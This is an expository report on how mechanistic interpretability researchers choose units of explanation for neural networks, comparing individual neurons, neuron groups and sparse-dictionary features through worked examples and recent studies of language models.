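# How to choose the units of explanation for neural network behaviour

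## What an explanation of a neural network is made of

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers choose the task and the procedure, but not the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. Nobody can read those steps directly from the weights, of which a large language model has billions. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work them out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

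Any account of those computations has to mention parts, and researchers disagree about what the parts of a neural network are. Software engineers face a similar difficulty when they have a compiled program without its source code. The program acts on a stretch of computer memory with no names attached, as an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, points out. The engineers must decide how to divide the memory into variables before they can ask what each variable means. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a search for the right unit of abstraction, which could be single neurons, whole layers, or something that cuts across both. In this report, a *unit of explanation* is anything that an explanation of a model's behaviour treats as a basic part.

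### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages, its layers. In the simplest kind, a layer takes in a list of numbers x and produces a new list

a = σ(Wx + b),

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for σ keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The list a is the layer's *activation* for that input. Each entry in the list is a *neuron*.

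Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model keeps a separate activation for every token at every layer. For each token, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

An activation with two neurons is a point on graph paper, and one with five thousand neurons is a point in a five-thousand-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons and can be pictured as an arrow. How far an activation extends along a direction is the sum of each neuron's value times its weight. A single neuron is the direction whose weight is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the rest.

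Researchers became interested in directions because some of them seem to represent concepts. In a well-known result on word embeddings (the lists of numbers a language system uses to represent words), taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Researchers can examine neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions, and Mueller and colleagues observe that finding the useful ones takes an extra tool, such as a classifier trained on the activations.

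The axes along which one writes down a point are a *basis*, and the same point has different coordinates in different bases. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use this fact to show that neurons can be arbitrary. Take an activation a that feeds into a next layer with weights W. Multiply the activation by any invertible table of numbers M, and multiply the weights by the inverse of M:

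Wa = (WM⁻¹)(Ma).

The next layer receives exactly what it received before, so the network gives the same output for every input, but each coordinate of the activation is now a different mixture of the old ones. If only linear steps like these act on an activation, none of its axes is special. A function like σ, which acts on each coordinate separately, breaks this equivalence and makes some axes special. This is a large part of the argument for using neurons as the units of explanation.

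### Testing whether an internal state matters

Researchers can read a network's internal state or change it. Reading takes less work. A researcher might collect a layer's activations on a thousand prompts, note which prompts the model refused to answer, and train a classifier (a "probe") to predict refusal from the activations. If the probe works, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) supports only the conclusion that one can decode refusal from that layer. The probe doesn't show that the layer produces refusal, since something earlier in the network might cause both the pattern in the layer and the refusal.

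To get further, one has to intervene by changing part of the internal state and seeing how the output changes. The standard technique is activation patching, and Lincroft and colleagues give a clear example. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum sentence again, overwriting the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. Copying the layer-20 activation at the token "Tower" was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A method for reading that activation as words had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third, so the readout alone would have given an unclear idea of what the activation could do.

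Mueller and colleagues give the measurement behind such experiments, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the internal state under test, z₁ is its natural value, z₂ is the value the experimenter puts in its place, and m is some measure of the output. For example, if m is the probability of "Rome" and the patch lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, the indirect effect is 0.7. Since z could be a neuron, a direction or a whole layer, people who disagree about units can still use the same test.

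A patch traces only the difference between two prompts, so the result depends heavily on where the replacement value comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several replacements for the Colosseum sentence. Patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre identifies the parts of the network that deal with the landmark. Using activations from an Italian translation instead identifies the parts that deal with the language of the prompt, and may not affect the parts that recall facts.

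The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose component C is active only when A and B both are. Restoring either A or B alone does nothing because the other is still inactive, so a test of sufficiency misses both, while a test of necessity finds both. If C needs only one of the two, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real language models contain spare components that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones, so a component can look less important than it is.

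### What "feature" means

Interpretability researchers most often call their units "features", a word with at least two meanings. It helps to borrow a distinction from philosophy of mind between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, and its *content*, which is what the representation is about. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network that classifies photographs, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction and the content might be a dog's snout.

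Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that "feature" is used both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. Williams had earlier collected examples in a post for interpretability researchers, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In one, Elhage and colleagues first treat features as things like the colour red, to which a neuron may respond, but later in the same paper they count curve detectors, which are parts of the network, as features. This ambiguity is harmless in most sentences, but it hides the need to ask both what a network represents (dogs, or merely fluffy things?) and which part of it does so.

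Researchers can choose units by starting with vehicles, such as neurons, and then looking for their contents. They can also start with a content, such as the concept of king safety in chess, and look for a vehicle that carries it, though there may not be one.

Researchers have proposed formal definitions of "feature" but have not agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues consider three without firmly committing to any. The first, any function of the input, would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude an unfamiliar chemical structure discovered by a protein-folding model. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally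 influences how the model expresses it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the representation space, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work in mechanistic interpretability, sorts uses of the word "feature" by what people are doing when they say it. People asked for a definition tend to say that features are the *computational primitives* of the network's algorithm, like the variables in a program's original source code. This assumes that there is one such algorithm and that someone can find it. Chan's experience with a small network that adds numbers on a clock face suggests how hard that can be. Chan and colleagues first checked every possible input and concluded that one layer was multiplying two quantities, x and y. Chan later guessed that the layer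 did this by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and taking the difference, which equals xy. Further work found that the layer was approximating an integral of trigonometric functions, so "it multiplies" was a fair description of what the layer did but didn't explain how.

Chan thinks that in practice researchers mostly use "feature" more loosely, to mean a prominent property of the input that the model represents, where manipulating the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The language of a text is a typical example. Much theoretical work simply assumes a set of features. The theorist writes down a list of them, feeds them to a small artificial network, and studies how the network stores them, without asking what features are.

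### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Chan gives an example where several of these uses apply to one network. A model classifies pictures of four kinds of object: red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. Researchers examine it on twenty pictures. One layer represents whether the object is red or blue and whether it is a cube or an egg, and the next layer uses these two properties to choose the word for the object. Other properties, such as a furry surface, help slightly, but we can ignore them for now.

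Some numbers make the example easier to work with. Let colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, let shape s be +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg, and let the layer's activation be (c, s). A red egg gives (+1, −1). Let the next layer compute a score for each answer and pick the highest:

- red cube: c + s
- red egg: c − s
- blue cube: −c + s
- blue egg: −c − s

For a picture of a red cube the scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the model answers correctly.

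The obvious way to divide this layer is into two units, colour and shape. It could also be divided into four, one for each kind of object, much as a software tester divides the possible inputs into classes and checks each class. A third option is to list all twenty pictures with the model's answer to each. The list is accurate, and Chan is willing to count it as a kind of understanding if it covers every input that matters, but it doesn't help predict the answer to a twenty-first picture. A list may still be the right level of detail for facts that a network has memorised one by one, such as the birthdays of celebrities.

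The step from properties to objects needs nothing more than a change of basis. Turn the axes through 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

| Object | c | s | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| Blue egg | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |
| Blue cube | −1 | +1 | 0 | √2 |
| Red egg | +1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

Each kind of object now lies alone on one half of an axis, with red cubes at the positive end of u, blue eggs at the negative end, and the other two kinds at the ends of v. The rotation loses no information, since c = (u − v)/√2 and s = (u + v)/√2 recover the old coordinates, and it preserves the distances between the four points.

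The scores even become simpler in the rotated coordinates. The score for "red cube" is √2 times u, and each of the other scores also depends on one coordinate instead of two. But interventions become more complicated. To turn a red cube into a blue cube, an experimenter using c and s flips only the sign of c, while one using u and v has to change both coordinates. Flipping the sign of u alone turns a red cube into a blue egg, changing both colour and shape. The two experimenters can make all the same edits and disagree only about which edits change one thing.

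A rotation produces only two axes, with an object at each end. A network with four separate neurons, one per kind of object, would be a different network, and Olah (2023) illustrates the difference with coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations*. Given one neuron per kind, a later neuron could respond to just red cubes and blue eggs by adding the neurons for those two kinds. It could not do this from c and s. Suppose it fired whenever pc + qs + t > 0, for some fixed p, q and t. Firing for red cubes and for blue eggs requires p + q + t > 0 and −p − q + t > 0, and adding these gives t > 0. But staying silent for the other two kinds requires, by the same addition, t ≤ 0. Using u and v does not help, because any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of c and s.

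A probe could miss this difference. In the four-neuron network, the sum of the red-cube and red-egg neurons detects red perfectly, but Olah remarks of the equivalent case that it seems wrong to say such a network has a "red" feature. By contrast, (c, s) and (u, v) describe the same activation, so there is no difference between them to find in the network. One description is more convenient for changing a colour and the other for reading off the answer.

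Researchers use different criteria to decide which description is best. Those who favour neurons prefer a description that uses the parts defined by the network's architecture. Those who train sparse dictionaries look for one that reconstructs each activation from a few entries in a large learned list. A third approach is to choose the concepts that account for most of the behaviour on a given task, preferring those that also help explain many other tasks.

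## The case for neurons

Turning the axes of the cubes-and-eggs layer by 45 degrees made no difference to the network, because the next layer only took weighted sums. The case for neurons starts from the fact that turning the axes can make a difference when a layer also applies a nonlinear function.

### How a nonlinear function singles out axes

The standard example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a layer with two neurons has the values (1, −1) before ReLU. ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that point 45 degrees anticlockwise gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result depends on the order.

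Adjusting the next layer's weights cannot always make up for this difference. Take the points (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 1) and (0, 0). If we rotate them first, they become (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). Later layers then receive the same input for both points, so the rotation has changed more than the network's coordinates.

A few changes of coordinates give the same result whether they are applied before or after ReLU. Suppose an invertible matrix M has this property, so that ReLU(Mx) = M ReLU(x) for every x. If x is 1 on axis i and 0 elsewhere, the equation implies that column i of M has no negative entries. Putting −1 on another axis j doesn't change the right-hand side, because ReLU turns the −1 into 0. Subtracting column j from column i must therefore leave every positive entry of column i unchanged, so column j is zero wherever column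 i is positive. Each row of M then has at most one positive entry. Since M is also invertible, it can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive amounts, so the neurons are the only axes, apart from order and scale, in which ReLU keeps the same form.

Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares them to bytes in a computer's memory. A processor has operations that act on bytes, so programs tend to keep related information within a byte instead of scattering it. Similarly, a function that acts on neurons makes a network more likely to line up its features with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee this. The derivation shows that neurons are special to the network's computation, but not that any of them corresponds to something a person would recognise.

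The coordinates of the residual stream, by contrast, should have no particular significance. Layers read from the stream and write to it through tables of weights, so one can rotate the stream and all of those tables together without changing the function. Yet Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) certain coordinates reach values up to twenty times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are common. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

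Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. One normalisation step depends slightly on the choice of axes, but the extreme coordinates remained when they replaced it with a version that doesn't. Rotating all the weights of a finished model barely changed its predictions, which made rounding errors an unlikely cause. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it rescales each coordinate of an update separately. They attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, but small models trained with plain gradient descent do not show it.

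Training can therefore make a coordinate special even where the architecture does not. Here the special coordinates seem to be a side effect that the model can work without, which is a reason not to assume that a privileged axis is meaningful.

### Working with the model's own parts

The neurons of a language model are mostly in its MLP blocks ("multilayer perceptrons"), which alternate with attention blocks that move information between tokens. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations a₁, a₂, and so on, and then multiplies them by a further table of weights, the down-projection. What it adds to the residual stream is

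a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where each v is a fixed direction belonging to one neuron. Llama 3.1 8B, which many of these studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. In recent models each neuron multiplies two quantities, a "gate" and a value, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Researchers often treat the two signs as separate units.

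Those who favour neurons value this sum because it is exact. The neurons are already in the model, and together they account for everything the MLP block writes. A learned dictionary is a second model that someone has to train, and it reproduces the original activations only approximately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the part it fails to reproduce enters the explanation as an error term that nobody can interpret. The paper adds that following a model through training with a dictionary takes considerable resources, since the model keeps changing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Goodfire, make the same case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, arguing that neurons let researchers begin studying the model without first transforming it into something else.

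These are good reasons to try neurons first, but they would matter little if individual neurons were unintelligible, as many researchers came to believe.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Knowing that this neuron is active tells us little about the text, and switching it off may disturb several unrelated abilities. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping directions.

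In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped to publish some of the best-known examples, including a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata proposed instead that neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs would think it arbitrary. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron signs have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

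Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. Someone who has watched the neuron develop can reasonably see "do it yourself" as an extension of "diy", but someone who wants to predict when the neuron will fire next still has to remember both phrases.

Another reply is to look at what a neuron writes instead of what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once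 about 1% of the time or less. This answers only part of the objection, because a neuron can still write different things on different occasions, and a reader who knows only that it fired has to work out which.

A stricter test is to name the concepts in advance and search for neurons that respond to one of them alone. Neuroscientists call such neurons "grandmother cells", after a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ran this search on TabPFN, a general-purpose model for data in tables. They had it predict four outcomes, such as admission, from hospital emergency records, and used the records' diagnostic codes as the concepts.

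They computed the mutual information between every neuron and every code, which measures how much the neuron's activation reveals about whether the code applies. They then ranked the 2,304 neurons for each code by mutual information. A neuron's *surprisal* for a code is −log p, where p is the fraction of neurons that do at least as well. Its *selectivity* is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes, so a neuron associated with only one code would score 1.

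The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, though this neuron ranked only fifth for that code by surprisal. On a different task, the neuron most strongly associated with transport accidents had a selectivity of 0.30. The best candidates were statistically significant on two of the four tasks, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no true grandmother cells.

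This study is weak evidence in either direction. It reports associations without any interventions, so even the best neuron might play no part in the predictions. Its "neurons" are also coordinates of the lists of numbers that pass between TabPFN's layers. The argument from ReLU applies to activations just after a nonlinear function, so it gives no reason to expect these coordinates to represent single concepts.

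### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to explain a behaviour, rather than what neurons respond to. In earlier comparisons, explanations built from neurons needed far more parts than explanations built from dictionary features. They noticed that the "neurons" in those comparisons were the coordinates of an MLP block's output. These are coordinates of the residual stream, and the down-projection has already mixed the real neurons together by that point. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection instead.

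The main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or add a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The test used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs for finding the important neurons and 40 held-out pairs for testing them.

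A set of important units is a *circuit*. To test one, the experimenters fix every neuron outside it at its average value over the dataset and measure how strongly the model still prefers the correct verb form. If m(C) is that preference with only the circuit C left free, m(M) the preference of the whole model, and m(∅) the preference with every neuron fixed, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

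If, for example, the three preferences are 3.9, 4.0 and 0.5, faithfulness is 3.4/3.5, or about 0.97. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and leaves everything else free. It should be close to 0, because if the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour.

Testing every possible set of neurons is out of the question, so one needs a quick estimate of each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in steps from one sentence of a pair to the other and averages the effect on the output. Arora and colleagues also used a method called RelP:

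importance = (change in the neuron's value between the two sentences) × (sensitivity of the output to the neuron).

RelP computes the sensitivity in a simplified copy of the model, which treats the nonlinear parts as constants fixed at their values for the given sentence. When a neuron multiplies two quantities g and u, this kind of calculation credits gu to each of them, or 2gu in total, so RelP halves the credit. RelP needs one backward pass through the network, while the paper's version of integrated gradients needed ten. The copy is used only to rank the neurons, and the final tests run on the original model.

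Moving from MLP outputs to real neurons made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of learned dictionary. RelP closed that gap, and a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete. Neurons also did well when they were ranked using single sentences instead of matched pairs, and they were competitive with dictionary features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

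The circuit of 200 neurons, out of 459,000, describes only what the MLP blocks contribute, because the attention blocks keep working normally throughout. Fixing a neuron at its average also preserves whatever it does equally in every sentence, so a neuron that always helps to produce a verb would look unnecessary. The 200 are those that help to choose between singular and plural. Finally, the dictionaries came from other researchers, and a better dictionary might need fewer features.

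### From a list of neurons to an explanation

A circuit of 200 neurons shows which neurons matter for the choice of verb, but explaining the choice also requires knowing what each one does, and the results there are less clear. Arora and colleagues looked up automatically generated descriptions for the neurons in a larger circuit of 500. For one important neuron, the description of positive activations is about the Portuguese word "podem", and the description of negative activations is about "direct references to objects or concepts". They concluded that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English only after reading the passages that activate it most. Another neuron's description is about chemical production. The description may be bad, or the neuron may have a second function unrelated to grammar, and we can't tell which from the circuit alone.

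They got closer to an explanation with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In a version of Llama trained for conversation, 257 neurons passed their threshold of importance. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then scaled the activations of each group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the answer from the capital to the state.

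These interventions are good evidence that some neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But the experimenters chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, even though the other 234 also passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the descriptions need to improve.

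Tigges and colleagues have since worked on better descriptions, using AI agents to run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. Given these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They used a model as the judge, whereas Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used human participants to compare neurons and dictionary features.

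Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) by only 2.9%. This suggests that an explanation can ignore most neurons most of the time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, and the number matters more than the share to a person trying to read an explanation. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that how interpretable neurons look depends on the prompts one examines, while the behaviours of most concern tend to appear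 in unexpected situations.

### Groups and combinations of neurons

If single neurons are too numerous and too ambiguous, a natural next step is to group them. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this without deciding in advance which behaviours to look for. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into communities. Then they tested each community on new prompts by removing it, and by removing everything else in the same layers.

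One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the damage from an intervention using the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. When they kept those six and four neurons that are active on almost any text, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the median was only 0.053.

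With the other neurons in those layers already off, switching off any one of the six made almost no difference, even though the strongest can produce most of the behaviour on its own. A researcher who switched off neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six matters. At least for this behaviour, the group is a better unit of explanation than the individual neurons.

Communities like this account for only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that explains the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true share may be higher, since their method uses only the last token of a prompt and can miss communities. Common phrases are the largest class of behaviours they found, and the model may well produce less routine behaviour in some other way.

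A community either includes a neuron or leaves it out. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, allow neurons to take part to different degrees. They record the activations of one MLP block on many tokens in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

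A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature, defined as a weighted combination of neurons. The procedure keeps only the largest weights and sets the others to zero. Y gives the amount of each feature in each token, and its entries can't be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted. Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". Two features with those same weights describe both days. They share the first neuron and differ in the other two. Shafran and colleagues found this pattern in practice, where the days of the week share a core set of neurons and also have others of their own.

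Shafran and colleagues compared 100 to 400 such features per layer with sparse autoencoders. Their features detected concepts in text about as well as publicly available autoencoders did. The features were better for steering, which means strengthening a feature to push the model's writing towards a concept, and they also steered better than directions computed from labelled examples. Autoencoders of the same size trained on the same data did worse, but Shafran and colleagues think more tuning would have helped those autoencoders.

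This approach gives up part of the original case for neurons, because researchers have to fit Z and Y, and their product only approximates the activations. But each feature is still a short list of the model's own neurons, so researchers can trace it back to those neurons and the tokens that activate them.

Dictionaries trained without any such restriction often learn entries that match neurons anyway. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate what an MLP block does to its input, and found that many of the entries were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies account for more than half of all dictionary activity. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the entries that appeared both times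 were copies of neurons.

Replacing MLP blocks with just their most active neurons gave poor predictions. Adding one trained linear correction to the output brought the predictions closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a dictionary entry, but its weaker activations were harder.

Neurons did much worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching neuron and the best-matching dictionary entry, then checked the text that activated each most. The dictionary entry responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, none of which stood for red alone, but some dictionary entries combined two to four neurons into a clean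 feature for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such combinations or the dictionary introduces them.

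## The case for features learned by sparse dictionaries

Those who favour dictionaries point to superposition as a reason to think that models really use combinations of neurons like the one for "red". A small example shows how superposition could work.

### Three features in two neurons

For example, a layer with two neurons might have to store three features. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. To store a feature, the network adds its arrow to the activation. To read a feature back, a later layer computes how far the activation extends along that feature's arrow and applies ReLU.

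| Features present | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers one feature perfectly and two at half strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel and the layer recovers none of them. Elhage and colleagues call this interference and note that a nonlinear function such as ReLU can filter some of it out.

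Superposition works well only when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Many properties of text are sparse. Most passages, for example, contain no Korean and no HTTP requests. More dimensions also help. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, all nearly at right angles, so any two features interfere only slightly. Each neuron then lies partly along many of these directions, so it responds to many unrelated things.

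Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and that polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict which of four equally common tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only before A, the model gets A right and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires before both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models whose neurons each have a single meaning and looked for ways to decompose ordinary models after training.

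### How a sparse autoencoder works

From millions of activations, researchers look for a long list of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of only a few of them. Because there are more directions than neurons, many different weighted sums can produce the same activation. Requiring almost all of the weights to be zero rules out most of these sums. Finding the sparsest sum exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate it.

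Let x be a layer's activation for one token. The *encoder* computes an activity fᵢ for each of the n entries in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + eᵢ).

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The list b is a fixed offset that the encoder subtracts from every activation, and the number eᵢ sets how good a match must be before entry i becomes active. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activation:

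x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, an arrow of length 1. Training adjusts w, e, b and d to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, the total activity multiplied by a positive number λ that the experimenter chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

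The loss penalises total activity because the more natural choice, the number of active entries, doesn't change when an activity changes slightly, so it gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. But an autoencoder could lower total activity without becoming any sparser by halving every activity and doubling the length of every arrow, which is why the arrows must have length 1. The penalty also makes activities too small. If one arrow points in exactly the same direction as an activation of length 1, the loss for an activity f is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activity is 0.9 instead of the correct value of 1.

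Later designs avoid this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept the k largest activities for each token, setting the rest to zero. Another design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry and leaves any activity above it unchanged.

Large dictionaries also tend to accumulate dead entries, which stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries could die without precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead entries on whatever the others fail to reconstruct.

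Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method for finding sparse sums, though more powerful ones exist. A method much stronger than the model's own layers might extract features that the model cannot. Their encoder is about as powerful as one MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract any feature the encoder can.

### Labels

Training produces numbered dictionary entries without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is most active, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. Researchers can also look at which next tokens become more likely when the entry is active. Bricken and colleagues treat this as a check on the label, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the model's output.

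Labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" has high recall because it covers all of those cases, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. A popular automatic scoring method depended mostly on recall, so it gave this label a high score. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

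Measuring precision with a large language model took too much compute, so Gao and colleagues tried labelling features with word patterns that contain gaps, which needs less. For one feature, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another, both were around 0.05. So the same dictionary can contain some features that are easy to describe and others that these patterns barely capture.

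### Why a dictionary might find the model's own variables

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model stores sparse features as overlapping directions, and any activation can be reconstructed from a few of them. A different set of directions, or dictionary, would usually need more directions per activation or leave a larger error, so a search for sparse reconstructions should find the model's own set. Barez and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved results of this kind for dictionaries whose directions are close enough to perpendicular. If such results carry over to language models, dictionary features are the variables that the model computes with, and neurons only store them.

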